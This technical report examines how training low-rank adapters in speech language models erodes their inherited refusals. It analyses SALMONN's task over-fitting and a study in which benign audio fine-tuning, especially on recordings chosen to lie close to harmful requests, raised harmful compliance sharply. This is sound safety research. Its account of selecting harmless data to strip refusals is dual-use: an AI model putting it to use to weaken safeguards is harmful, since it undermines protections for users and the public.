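# Loss of refusals when speech models are trained with low-rank adapters on their language model

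## Speech models, refusals and low-rank adapters

In this report, a speech model is a text language model that also accepts recorded sound. It can transcribe a recording, translate it, or answer a spoken question. Most builders of open speech models start with a text model that already holds a conversation and declines some harmful requests, attach components that process audio, and train the result on recordings. Many of them change the text model only through a small add-on called a low-rank adapter, or LoRA adapter. Few people have tested directly whether that small change makes the model lose some of its refusals.

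### From a spoken question to a written answer

A speech model of this type has three parts. An audio encoder turns sound into a sequence of feature vectors. A connector turns those vectors into ones that the text model can take as input. The text model, called the backbone, writes the reply. *SALMONN* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a much-copied example from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, has two encoders (Whisper for speech and BEATs for other sounds), a connector, and the chat model Vicuna as its backbone.

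Suppose someone takes three seconds to ask how to unblock a sink. SALMONN's encoders emit 50 frames of features per second, so the question becomes 150 frames. The connector, a small network called a Q-Former, works on windows of 17 frames, about a third of a second each. It uses attention with a trainable query vector to condense each window into one vector. By the formula in the paper, the question becomes nine vectors, each as wide as Vicuna's word vectors. These take the place of a typed question in Vicuna's input, next to a written instruction such as "answer the question in the audio".

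The rest is ordinary text generation. The backbone passes the sequence through its layers, uses the hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token (word-piece), and generates the reply one token at a time. It never receives a transcript, so if the question had been about making a weapon, the backbone would have had to get that from the nine vectors alone.

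Connectors differ considerably in how much they compress audio. SALMONN passes its language model about three vectors per second of sound. Granite-speech, an IBM model based on the same Q-Former idea, passes ten (Saon, Dekel and colleagues, 2025, *Granite-speech*). Other models use a plain projector of one or two layers.

### Where the refusals come from

A language model fresh from pre-training continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, trace that tendency to the later stages of instruction tuning, in which the model trains on example requests with good replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between replies guide the training. Both stages normally use text.

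Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* that safety-trained models usually begin a refusal with the token "I", as in "I'm sorry", and an ordinary answer with a word such as "The" or "Sure". In these models, the hidden states for harmful and harmless questions also form two separate clusters. Training that moves the final hidden state from one cluster towards the other can therefore turn a refusal into an answer, even if the model's knowledge is unchanged.

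The speech stage seldom repeats this safety training. Speech instruction tuning uses triples of audio, instruction and text answer, for tasks such as transcription, translation, captioning and emotion recognition. None of the twelve tasks that Tang and colleagues list for SALMONN teaches the model to decline anything. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) studied three newer speech models that do refuse most harmful spoken requests. They argue that these refusals come from text training and were never reinforced with audio safety data. They think this makes the refusals fragile. Audio safety data was also scarce, and for their 2025 work Yang and colleagues found no safety dataset made for audio models and had to run a text dataset through a speech synthesiser.

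A speech model can also inherit refusals only if its text backbone had them to begin with. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) typed 350 harmful questions into several text backbones, five times each. Qwen-7B-Chat gave at least one harmful answer to 8.10% of the questions, and Vicuna-7B did so for 68.19%. Yang and colleagues describe the Vicuna models as not safety-aligned at all. SALMONN, the best-known speech model with an adapter, is built on Vicuna, so it may have had few refusals to lose in training.

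### What a low-rank adapter changes

Much of the work inside a backbone consists of multiplying vectors by large weight matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues, in *LoRA*, proposed leaving those matrices alone and learning a compact correction to them:

W' = W + (α/r) · BA

Here W is an original weight matrix with d_out rows and d_in columns. A is a new matrix with r rows and d_in columns, and B is a new matrix with d_out rows and r columns. Training changes only A and B. The number r is the rank, α is a constant that the builder picks before training, and W' is the matrix the model effectively uses. The quotient α/r is the scaling factor, though some papers give that name to α alone. B starts out filled with zeros, so W' equals W before the first training step.

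For an input vector x, the layer computes Wx as before and then adds (α/r)·B(Ax). The vector Ax has r entries, so with r = 8 the added term can change the layer's output in at most eight independent directions, however long training runs.

Low-rank adapters greatly reduce how many numbers are trained. A square matrix W that is 5,120 wide, the width of Vicuna's 13-billion-parameter version, holds 5,120 × 5,120 = 26,214,400 numbers. At rank 8, A and B hold 8 × 5,120 = 40,960 each, or 81,920 together, which is one trained number for every 320 in W. In general, r(d_in + d_out) trained numbers replace d_in × d_out (*Bayesian-LoRA*, 2026). Rank 64, which Granite-speech uses, would take 655,360 numbers for a matrix of this width, or 2.5% of the original.

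Training an adapter with only 0.3% of the weights does not limit the change in behaviour to 0.3%. The rank limits how many directions the correction can take but not its size, and the scaling factor multiplies whatever the adapter has learned. If one of the eight directions lines up with the difference between refusing and answering, the adapter could weaken refusals even if the other seven do nothing. Hsu and colleagues note that in text models researchers have seen safety training weaken under LoRA as well as under training of all the weights.

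As long as W and the adapter stay separate, anyone can lower the scaling factor after training, and a factor of zero restores the original matrix exactly. Some developers add the correction into W once training ends, which saves computation but means the factor can no longer be adjusted.

### Three ways to treat the backbone

A builder can freeze the backbone and train only the connector. *SLM* (2023) does this by placing a small trained connector, which it calls an adapter, between a frozen speech encoder and a frozen language model. The language model then processes typed requests with the same weights as before, so its refusals of them cannot change. Its refusals of spoken requests have no such guarantee, because the connector may produce vectors unlike any in the backbone's safety training. This approach may also limit the model's capability, because a connector alone may be too weak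 to bridge the gap between speech and text, as *BLSP-KD* (2024) argues.

The next option is an adapter inside the backbone, trained together with the connector. *On decoder-only architecture for speech-to-text and large language model integration* (2023) did this a few months before SALMONN. It put LoRA on four attention matrices in every layer of a LLaMA model, while SALMONN adapts only the query and value matrices. Besides the adapter's placement, meaning which matrices and layers it modifies, builders choose when it is active. Granite-speech switches it on when the prompt contains audio and off for pure text, so the text model's safety behaviour stays intact in text mode. *BLSP-KD* applies the adapter to speech tokens only.

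Without such a switch, the adapter also changes how the model handles typed input, and the model can lose much of its ability on text tasks. *VoiceTextBlender* (2024) includes a 3-billion-parameter model whose backbone was trained with LoRA on speech data alone. It did about as well on speech tasks as the version trained on mixed data, but its scores fell to nearly zero on two text benchmarks, including one of school mathematics, and close to the 25% expected from guessing on a four-choice knowledge test. Adding text examples to the training data preserved those abilities. Neither result concerns refusals, but they show that a low-rank update can severely damage a model's text abilities while its speech performance still looks good.

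The remaining choice is full fine-tuning, which can change every weight of the backbone, as in the chat stage of Qwen-Audio, a speech model from Alibaba. For the matrix above, this means training 26.2 million numbers instead of 81,920, with no limit on the rank of the change. Full fine-tuning gives the builder the most room to fit the audio tasks, but it overwrites the original matrix, so restoring the old behaviour requires a saved copy of the old weights.

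### Fewer refusals, more harm, or neither

Refusal drift is a fall in the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests, caused by training that was not meant to change that rate. To measure it, researchers give the model the same harmful requests before and after the training and count the refusals. Most papers instead report the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, under names such as attack success rate or jailbreak success rate.

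The refusal rate can fall without an equal rise in harmful answers, because a model can also respond without refusing or complying. For example, a model might refuse 90 of 100 harmful spoken requests and answer 10 before speech training. Afterwards, it might refuse 40, answer 15 and transcribe the other 45. Its refusal rate would have fallen by 50 percentage points, while its rate of harmful answers would have risen by 5.

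Which of these changes appear in the results depends on the scoring method. Roh and colleagues use a classifier to label every reply harmful or benign, and a bare transcript of the request would normally count as benign. Hsu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the reply contains none of a list of refusal phrases. By that rule, the imaginary model's attack success rate rises from 10% to 60%. Measured rates also depend on the number of tries per question. In the 2024 tests on typed questions, Qwen-7B-Chat's rate was 2.17% when Yang and colleagues counted every attempt separately and 8.10% when they counted a question if at least one of five replies was bad.

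Saon and colleagues gave Granite-speech harmful written instructions from established safety benchmarks, paired with faint noise or real speech. The model repeated each instruction word for word, transcribed any speech, and carried out none of the instructions. Saon and colleagues conclude that the speech interface keeps the text model's strong refusal behaviour. The test supports a low harmful compliance rate in speech mode, but it is weak evidence about refusals, because the speech side of Granite was trained on transcription and translation, and a model with that training might well repeat a request for a cake recipe in the same way.

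SALMONN-7B gave at least one harmful answer to 32.76% of plain typed questions, against 68.19% for its Vicuna backbone. This makes the speech model appear safer, but Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to a large number of irrelevant replies. They found that SALMONN-7B's replies to spoken harmful questions begin with mostly the same words whether the judge model labelled them safe or harmful, whereas the safe replies of Qwen2-Audio, a later Alibaba model, are mostly explicit refusals. For the 13-billion-parameter SALMONN, the share of questions that drew at least one harmful answer fell slightly, from 48.76% to 45.43%, but the share of attempts that did so rose from 21.26% to 38.86%.

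Tang and colleagues had already described the underlying fault, which they call task over-fitting, where the model performs a task it was trained on, such as transcription, whatever the instruction. SALMONN followed the instruction on only 29% of spoken general-knowledge questions before a short final training stage meant to fix this, and on 98% afterwards. A model that follows so few instructions would probably give few useful answers to harmful questions too, so improving its instruction following could raise its harmful compliance rate without removing any refusals. This is an inference, and Tang and colleagues did not measure it.

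### What kinds of evidence exist

Few studies have directly tested refusals in speech models, and the two already mentioned have different limits. Roh and colleagues trained finished speech models further with LoRA on harmless audio and compared harmful compliance before and after. This isolates the effect of the further training, but the models' builders had already joined audio to text, so the comparison does not measure the effect of that first step. Yang and colleagues (2024) compared finished speech models with the text models they were built on. Their comparison includes the effect of joining audio to text, but the connector, the adapter or full fine-tuning, and the data all changed at once, so a difference cannot be attributed to any one of them.

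Tests of instruction following give only indirect evidence about refusals. *Speech-IFEval* (2025) measures how well a speech model still follows written instructions, separately from how well it perceives speech. Its forgetting rate, the relative change from the text backbone to the speech model, was −50.20 for SALMONN and −54.90 for LTU-AS, another speech model with LoRA adapters. DeSTA2, whose training method aims to prevent forgetting, reached an instruction-following rate of 89.23. Refusals and instruction following both come from the backbone's later text training, so a heavy loss of one is a reason to suspect a loss of the other. It doesn't establish that loss, because a model could forget how to format a list and still refuse when it should.

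The remaining evidence comes from text and vision models. Roh and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless instruction data lowers refusal rates in text models, and work on vision-language models that attributes the loss of refusals to a bias towards compliance learned during multimodal instruction tuning. Applying these results to speech models takes an extra assumption, because the inputs differ. A text model is fine-tuned on words, the same kind of input on which it learned to refuse, while the backbone of a speech model receives mostly connector vectors. The same rank or number of training steps therefore may not do the same damage.

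## What SALMONN's adapter learns during speech training

Tang and colleagues ran several experiments to test whether SALMONN could still do what its backbone, Vicuna, could do before speech training, such as answer a question or write a story. After the main part of the training it mostly couldn't, and the adapter seems to be the main reason. None of the experiments involved a harmful request.

### The size and settings of the adapter

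SALMONN's language model is the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, a LLaMA model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Tang and colleagues froze Vicuna and both audio encoders, and trained only the Q-Former and the LoRA adapter. The adapter modifies the query and value matrices in Vicuna's self-attention layers. Roughly, the query matrix helps determine which earlier positions each position attends to, and the value matrix shapes the information it gets from them.

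The adapter's rank is 8 and its scaling factor is 4.0. The 4.0 is more likely to be α/r, which would multiply the adapter's output by 4, than α alone, which would multiply it by 0.5. In the model card for a 7-billion-parameter version, Tang and colleagues suggest lowering α to 28 when users compress the model to save memory, so the normal value must be higher, and α = 32 with r = 8 gives 4. Even with this multiplier, the change to Vicuna's layers need not be large, because training can compensate with smaller numbers in A and B.

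Tang and colleagues put the number of trained parameters at about 33 million, or 0.24% of the whole model, without splitting it between connector and adapter. The split is easy to work out. At rank 8, a matrix of Vicuna's width needs 81,920 trained numbers. Vicuna-13B has 40 layers, each with one query matrix and one value matrix:

81,920 × 2 × 40 = 6,553,600

The adapter therefore has about 6.6 million of the trained parameters, a fifth of the total, and the Q-Former has the other 26 million or so. The adapter has about 0.05% as many parameters as Vicuna.

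### Three stages of training

Every training example follows the chat template that Vicuna's makers had used. The user's part contains the audio vectors followed by a written instruction, and the assistant's part contains the target answer. Speech training therefore adjusts the way Vicuna replies as a chat assistant.

The pre-training stage uses only transcription and audio captioning. For transcription, Tang and colleagues used 960 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and 1,000 hours of GigaSpeech, another speech corpus. For captioning, they used 2,800 hours of WavCaps and two smaller datasets. These tasks need little reasoning and teach the untrained connector and adapter to convey what people said and which sounds occurred.

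Instruction tuning then expands training to twelve tasks and about 2.3 million examples. The table groups the tasks by the kind of answer they teach. The grouping and percentages are derived from the counts in the paper.

| Kind of answer | Tasks | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, in words or speech sounds | speech recognition, phone recognition, overlapping speakers | 824,000 | 35% |
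| Answer to a generated question | questions about speech, sounds and music | 646,000 | 27% |
| Label or verdict | same speaker or not, gender, emotion | 552,000 | 23% |
| Translation | English to Chinese | 290,000 | 12% |
| Caption | sounds, music | 55,000 | 2% |

In more than half of the examples, the expected answer is a transcript or a label. Tang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the question-answering examples from transcripts and captions, and told it to make the answers "simple and clear". So even the most open-ended of the twelve tasks probably taught short replies.

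The model has to read the instruction during training because the same LibriSpeech recordings are used for transcription, phone recognition, gender recognition and question answering, and only the written instruction indicates which task to do. SALMONN learned to tell the trained instructions apart but had trouble with instructions it was not trained on.

The last stage, activation tuning, is much smaller than the earlier ones. Tang and colleagues reduced the adapter's scaling factor, which brings back longer and more varied replies, and had SALMONN write twelve stories about audio clips with this lower setting. They then trained the model on those stories for twelve steps, one story per step. Each step raises the probability of every token in the story, given the audio, the instruction and the preceding tokens. The stage needs no human writing because the model generates the training text.

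### Why the model transcribes when told to answer

Tang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain task over-fitting, the habit that made SALMONN write a spoken question down when told to answer it. Let X be the audio, I the instruction and Y a possible answer:

P(Y | X, I) = P(Y | X) · P(I | Y, X) / P(I | X)

The left-hand side is the probability of an answer given both the audio and the instruction, and training raises it for the correct answer. P(Y | X), which Tang and colleagues call the intrinsic conditional language model, is the probability of that answer given the audio alone. P(I | Y, X) measures how well the instruction fits the answer. P(I | X) is the same for every candidate answer, so it does not affect how they compare.

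Suppose a recording contains the question "What is the highest mountain in the world?" and the written instruction is to answer it. Two candidate outputs are a transcript of the question and "Mount Everest". After speech training, suppose the transcript is 1,000 times as probable as the answer given the audio alone, and the instruction raises the odds of the answer over the transcript by a factor of 100. The transcript is still 10 times as probable as the answer. If further training cuts the 1,000 to 10, the answer becomes 10 times as probable as the transcript, even though the model handles the instruction exactly as it did before.

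Tang and colleagues give two reasons why speech training would tilt P(Y | X) this way. First, the instructions are simpler than those in text-only instruction tuning, and the answers are less complex and less varied. Second, in transcription and captioning, the audio nearly determines the answer. The model ends up favouring text that sticks closely to the audio, especially short transcripts.

Bayes' rule holds for any probability distribution, so the formula alone can't show which term is at fault. The network computes P(Y | X, I) directly and never multiplies these terms. A model that had stopped responding to unfamiliar instructions would behave the same way, with the fault in P(I | Y, X). But Tang and colleagues also checked P(Y | X) by giving the model audio without an instruction and comparing the per-token probabilities of a caption, the kind of reply it wrongly fell back on, and a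 proper story. Before activation tuning, the caption was clearly more probable, and the gap narrowed over the twelve steps. With the story instruction included, the caption was still more probable at first, but the story then became more probable. This supports their account, though the model rarely if ever received audio without an instruction in training, so its probabilities there may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

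### How much instruction following the model lost

The following rate is the share of test cases in which SALMONN did what the instruction said. Tang and colleagues report it for four tasks that were not among the twelve:

- Answering general-knowledge questions that a synthetic voice reads out. This is the rise from 29% to 98% already mentioned.
- Slot filling, which means pulling a detail such as a time or a name out of a spoken sentence. It rose from 77% to 99%.
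- Writing a story based on a sound clip, which rose from 0% to 100%.
- Answering a spoken question from the background noise, for example guessing from gunfire where the speaker is. This rose from 4% to 73%.

The repair did fairly little harm to performance on the trained tasks. Word error rates stayed at 2.1% and 4.9% on the two LibriSpeech test sets, and the GigaSpeech rate rose from 9.1% to 10.0%. Captioning declined more, with one of its two quality scores falling from 47.6 to 40.3.

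Before the repair, SALMONN could already do some tasks it had not trained on. It translated English speech into German and Japanese with scores of 19.7 and 22.0, compared with 16.5 and 15.6 for a pipeline that sends Whisper's transcript to Vicuna. It also extracted keywords about as well as that pipeline. The tasks that failed were mainly those whose answers look like nothing in the training set. A German translation resembles the Chinese translations SALMONN trained on, but none of its twelve training tasks calls for anything like a long story.

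For spoken questions and slot filling, Tang and colleagues failed an output only if it was close to a transcript of the recording, with a word error rate below 30%. A refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" would therefore count as following the instruction. For stories, any output under 50 words failed, so the same refusal would count as not following it. The 98% shows that SALMONN stopped transcribing, but not whether it would refuse a request.

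### What happens when the adapter is taken out

To see which behaviour depends on the adapter, Tang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a model. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. They computed the perplexity of correct answers to five tasks after each training stage. For the first two stages, they also measured it with the adapter removed, which leaves the original Vicuna to process the vectors from the trained Q-Former.

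| State of the model | Transcripts | Captions | Phone sequences | Stories | Questions about background sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 1.1 | 5.2 | 270 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| The same, adapter removed | 5.9 | 40 | 100 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| After instruction tuning | 1.1 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| The same, adapter removed | 5.7 | 40 | 92 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| After activation tuning | 1.1 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

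Removing the adapter makes transcripts and captions far less probable, so much of the model's skill at the trained tasks depends on the adapter's 6.6 million parameters. The adapter has the opposite effect on stories and answers about background sound, which become more probable without it.

The suppression was strongest after pre-training, when the model had been trained only on transcripts and captions. At that point the adapter doubled the perplexity of answers about background sound, from 2.7 to 5.4, and nearly tripled the perplexity of phone sequences, which the model had not yet learned to write. Instruction tuning with twelve tasks reduced the effect but did not remove it. This fits the idea that narrow training data does the most harm to tasks it doesn't cover.

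A perplexity of 2.4 instead of 2.2 could be enough to explain a following rate of zero, because perplexity is an average per token and the differences multiply. A 100-token story is about 6,000 times less probable at the higher perplexity.

The story column is biased because Tang and colleagues generated the reference stories with the adapter turned down, so a model without the adapter would give them a higher probability. The transcript and caption columns don't have this bias because their reference answers come from existing datasets. The evidence that the trained tasks depend on the adapter is therefore stronger than the evidence that the adapter suppresses untrained tasks, although the following rates also suggest suppression.

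### Which examples repaired the model

Tang and colleagues also tried other material for the last stage, and their comparison shows what kind of training undoes the damage. Besides the stories about audio, they tested question answering with long answers, transcription of long recordings, and stories with the audio left out, so that the adapter trained on text alone. In a further variant the model trained on the audio stories while the Q-Former stayed fixed, leaving only the adapter to change. Tang and colleagues report these following rates:

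| Material for the last stage | Spoken questions | Stories | Questions about background sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 0% | 4% |
| Stories about audio | 98% | 100% | 73% |
| Long answers to questions | 93% | 100% | 71% |
| Long transcripts | 28% | 0% | 3% |
| Stories, text only | 32% | 3% | 3% |
| Stories about audio, adapter only | 96% | 100% | 65% |

Long transcripts had no effect, so length alone was not enough. Long answers to questions worked nearly as well as stories, but the model then repeated itself in 4.6% of its responses, compared with 0.1% for stories. Tang and colleagues attribute the repetition to the answers being less varied.

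The most informative result is that after text-only training on stories, the model still wouldn't write a story about a sound. Tang and colleagues explain that such training changes how the model responds to a transcript T of the speech, P(Y | T, I), but not how it responds to the audio vectors X, P(Y | X, I). Even with the same frozen backbone and adapter, the model's behaviour on typed input and on audio can apparently change separately.

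The variant with a fixed Q-Former worked almost as well as full activation tuning on spoken questions and stories, and somewhat less well on background sound. This suggests that the connector's vectors already contained the necessary information, and that the problem was how the adapted backbone responded to them. Together with the perplexities, this result is the best evidence that the adapter, not the connector, caused the task over-fitting. It doesn't quite prove this, because a change in one part can compensate for a fault in another.

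### Answers that came back wrong

After activation tuning, SALMONN tried to answer nearly every spoken question but got only 41% of them right. Vicuna, given Whisper transcripts of the same questions, got 77% right. Tang and colleagues again suspect the adapter, writing that LoRA may cause the backbone to "forget" some of its common-sense knowledge.

Accuracy rose from 19% to 41% because the model attempted more questions. Before the repair it attempted only 29% of them and got about two in three of those right. Afterwards it got about two in five right. Some of that drop may be because the few questions it answered earlier were easier. The twelve stories got the model to answer far more often but did not bring back Vicuna's accuracy.

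Forgetting is a plausible explanation, but the comparison can't establish it. Vicuna received text and SALMONN received audio vectors, so some of the gap may come from the input. *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models* (2025) attributes such losses to both causes, and one of its examples separates them. Freeze-Omni, a speech model with a completely frozen backbone, loses nothing on typed input but does much worse on spoken input, which can't be due to forgetting because the backbone never changed. Typing the same questions into SALMONN with the adapter on would have shown how much of the 36-point gap was forgetting, but Tang and colleagues don't report that test.

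Later work makes forgetting in speech models more plausible. *Speech-IFEval* reports that models perform significantly worse after speech-text training than the original text models did. If such a loss survives activation tuning, SALMONN could perform much worse on other tasks despite its 98% following rate on spoken questions. *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis* (2025) proposes that training on speech disrupts a model's competence with text by shifting which of its parameters matter most.

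*Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers* (2026) warns that training a text model on very large amounts of speech can cause severe forgetting. To avoid this, its method skips instruction tuning on speech. Instead, it takes the difference between a text model's weights before and after instruction tuning and adds that difference to the speech-trained model. Forgetting in SALMONN is milder in one respect, because Vicuna's weights never changed and still contain anything the model "forgot" when the adapter was trained.

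### What this implies for refusals

Tang and colleagues did not measure refusals, so extending the story result to refusals is an inference, but a fairly strong one for the model after instruction tuning. All 2.3 million examples train the model to carry out the instruction, mostly in a few words. The Bayes argument counts against refusals because their wording hardly depends on the audio (the same apology fits thousands of recordings) and because they resemble none of the twelve tasks. In these respects, refusals are closer to the stories, which the model stopped writing altogether, than to the German translations, which it still produced.

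Refusals usually begin with "I", but training on hundreds of thousands of transcripts teaches the model to begin with the speaker's first word. If someone asks aloud "How do I make a weapon?", the most likely first token becomes "How", and the model would then transcribe the rest of the question instead of refusing or giving a harmful answer.

The split between written instructions and recorded material in SALMONN's training data may weaken refusals further. Tang and colleagues note in the model card that they trained SALMONN only on written commands, and that its ability to follow spoken ones emerged without training. The adapter was therefore trained extensively to apply written instructions to whatever a recording contains, which may lead the model to comply when a harmful request is spoken and the written instruction is a harmless one such as "answer the question".

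The effect of activation tuning on refusals is much harder to predict. Training on twelve stories restored question answering, which the stories didn't contain, so it probably reduced a general bias and allowed Vicuna's earlier behaviour to return. If so, some refusals should return as well. But so would the ability to give useful answers to harmful questions, and the stories are examples of doing at length what the user asked. Much would also depend on how often the backbone originally refused, and Vicuna did not refuse often. As a small experiment, a developer with a safer backbone could turn the adapter down, collect the model's replies to a few dozen harmful recordings, and add the refusals to the stories used in the last stage of training.

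The failure of the text-only stories suggests that safety examples meant to make a speech model refuse more often would need to include audio. If refusals behave like stories, retraining the adapter on written examples would make the model decline more typed requests but still answer spoken ones, and a safety test that used only typed requests would miss the problem. Twelve steps of training is very little, and a longer run on text might carry over to audio. Still, the result favours safety data in synthesised speech, which Yang and colleagues used for their 2025 work.

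## Refusal loss measured in speech models tuned with LoRA

SALMONN's developers never tested it on harmful requests. In an April 2026 study, Roh and colleagues measured harmful answers from three speech models before and after training LoRA adapters in them on harmless recordings. The harmful compliance rate rose in most runs, in one case from 4.62% to 87.12%, but fell in others.

### The models, the adapters and the tests

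The three models have backbones of about 7 billion parameters. Audio Flamingo 3, from Nvidia, passes the output of a Whisper encoder through a small two-layer projector. Kimi-Audio, from Moonshot AI, has two encoders, one of which reduces sound to a limited set of codes and so discards much of the speaker's voice. Qwen2.5-Omni, from Alibaba, also uses a Whisper encoder and shares its text backbone, Qwen2.5-7B, with Audio Flamingo 3.

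Roh and colleagues froze the audio encoders and trained only the adapters in the backbones, with these settings:

| Model | Rank | α | Learning rate | Epochs | Batch size | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 16 | 32 | 0.00002 | 3 | 8 | All attention and feed-forward matrices |
| Kimi-Audio | 16 | 32 | 0.0002 | 5 | 16 | All attention and feed-forward matrices |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 8 | 16 | 0.0001 | 3 | 8 | All linear layers of the Thinker, the part that writes text |

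The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. The scaling factor α/r is 2 in all three models, half of SALMONN's probable value of 4, but these adapters cover far more of the backbone than SALMONN's, which changed only the query and value matrices. Each model had a single configuration, so the study can't show the effect of rank or placement.

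The main training set has 6,083 spoken factual questions from native speakers in 11 English accent regions. Its answers are very short, such as "1955" for "When was the polio vaccine developed?" A second set has 600 written questions that a speech synthesiser read out in 11 accents, and a third has 3,000 multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers. Roh and colleagues also trained Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on a fourth set, drawn from emotion recognition, whose answers include written-out reasoning. None of the four sets is meant to teach a model to refuse.

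For the main test, the researchers used AdvBench, a list of 520 requests for things such as malicious software, violence and fraud, and had Google's text-to-speech service read them aloud. Every harmful request therefore came in the same synthetic voice. Real speakers have different accents and may hesitate or sound angry, and the study does not show whether the tuned models would refuse them more or less often.

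The second test set seems to be misnamed. Roh and colleagues call it SafetyBench and describe 939 harmful prompts in five categories, but *SafetyBench* (2023) is a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions. The total of 939 and all five category sizes match the questions that Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected in *Do-Not-Answer*. Many of those questions are milder than AdvBench's. Some ask for medical or legal advice, and 50 treat the chatbot as a human being. Wang and colleagues accept general advice with a suitable disclaimer as a safe reply, so a model can do well on this set without refusing much. AdvBench therefore measures refusals better, and the rates below come from it unless otherwise stated.

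### How much the choice of harmless data mattered

Before tuning, Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers to 4.62% of the AdvBench requests, Audio Flamingo 3 to 7.69% and Qwen2.5-Omni to 0.19% (one of 520). On the second set, the rates were 14.16%, 11.71% and 3.41%, respectively.

Roh and colleagues hypothesized that harmless recordings would do the most damage when their numerical representations lie close to those of harmful requests, even if the topics have nothing in common. They compared such recordings with random ones and with recordings that lie far from harmful requests. The table gives the lowest and highest rates over all runs of each kind on the main training set. These ranges are derived from the study's separate results for several subset sizes and measures of similarity.

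| Model | Before tuning | Random recordings | Recordings close to harmful requests | Recordings far from harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 13.85–24.62% | 2.88–32.12% | 1.35–5.96% |
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62% | 2.88–32.69% | 1.54–87.12% | 0.19–21.54% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 5.19–12.31% | 2.50–37.69% | 1.73–10.77% |

The runs in the random recordings column are the closest to what an ordinary developer would do. The rate rose in eight of these nine runs, and it roughly doubled or tripled for Audio Flamingo 3. The random subsets differed in size, so they also allow a rough comparison of training lengths.

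Kimi-Audio had the highest rate, 87.12%, giving harmful answers to 453 of the 520 requests after training on recordings that a human reviewer would have found innocent. Roh and colleagues point out that moderating the content of the training data would not have caught the problem. Training on recordings far from harmful requests kept Audio Flamingo 3 below its original rate in all six runs, but Qwen2.5-Omni's rate rose in all six. Roh and colleagues suggest that a rate as low as 0.19% is fragile under any further training.

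Some results did not fit the hypothesis. Training on recordings that were close to harmful requests by one measure of similarity lowered Audio Flamingo 3's rate at every subset size. Roh and colleagues also predicted that smaller and closer subsets would do more harm, but the rate was highest with the largest subset for Audio Flamingo 3 and with the middle-sized subset for Qwen2.5-Omni.

The other training sets had uneven effects. After tuning on close recordings from the second and third sets, Kimi-Audio's rate was between 33.08% and 71.15%, while Qwen2.5-Omni's stayed at or below 1.54%. Audio Flamingo 3's rose to as much as 25.38% on the synthesised questions but fell slightly on the multiple-choice questions. On the fourth set, which included written-out reasoning, both models stayed within about one percentage point of their original rates. Roh and colleagues credit the reasoning, because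 they saw a model start to comply and then correct itself when it recognised the harm. But Qwen2.5-Omni also hardly changed on the second and third sets, which had no reasoning, so the explanation may be unnecessary for that model.

A small experiment with background noise gives some reason to doubt the 87.12% result. Roh and colleagues added noise to the main training recordings for Kimi-Audio without changing the words, and selected close recordings in the same way and in the same proportion as for the 87.12% result. The rate after tuning was 18.46% with traffic noise and 0.96% with café noise, the latter below the model's original rate. Either the effect depends heavily on how the training audio sounds, or rates vary widely between training runs.

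Only repeated runs could separate these explanations, but Roh and colleagues report no repeats with different random seeds and no error ranges. With 520 test requests, chance in which requests were chosen could shift the rate by about 2 percentage points either way at a rate of 5% and about 4 at a rate of 30%, which is small enough to ignore here. Chance in training could have a much larger effect, since each run starts from random numbers in the adapter's A matrix and sees the examples in a random order. On random recordings, Kimi-Audio's rate was 2.88% at one subset size and 32.69% at the next. Dozens of runs support the finding that harmless tuning often raises harmful compliance, but there is much less support for explanations of why one particular run came out higher than another.

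A model that had become worse at everything might also stop refusing, so Roh and colleagues tested the models on four reasoning tasks from the Big-Bench Hard benchmark. After tuning, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 58.4% for Kimi-Audio and from 52.5% to 48.5% for Audio Flamingo 3, and rose slightly for Qwen2.5-Omni. They conclude that tuning left the models' general ability almost intact. But all four tasks have two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. Audio Flamingo 3 was close to that before tuning, so its score had little room to fall, and Kimi-Audio fell from 68.0% to 51.6% on one of the tasks. The results therefore support the conclusion convincingly only for Qwen2.5-Omni.

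### The same words as text and as sound

Roh and colleagues also tuned Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on written transcripts of the selected recordings instead of the recordings themselves. The adapter settings, the examples and the number of training steps stayed the same. For the smallest subset, the harmful compliance rates were:

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning on transcripts | After tuning on recordings |
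|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 2.12% | 20.19% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 16.35% | 9.42% |

Text tuning made Audio Flamingo 3 safer than before, while audio tuning on the same questions made it much less safe. Both kinds of tuning made Qwen2.5-Omni less safe, and text tuning had the larger effect. An adapter of the same size and placement can therefore preserve or weaken refusals depending on its training input and the model, so its settings alone are not enough to predict refusal loss.

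The result from SALMONN's text-only stories suggested that text training might not carry over to spoken input, but in Qwen2.5-Omni a much longer run on text carried over strongly, in the harmful direction. Written safety examples might therefore also carry over to speech in some models, although neither experiment used any.

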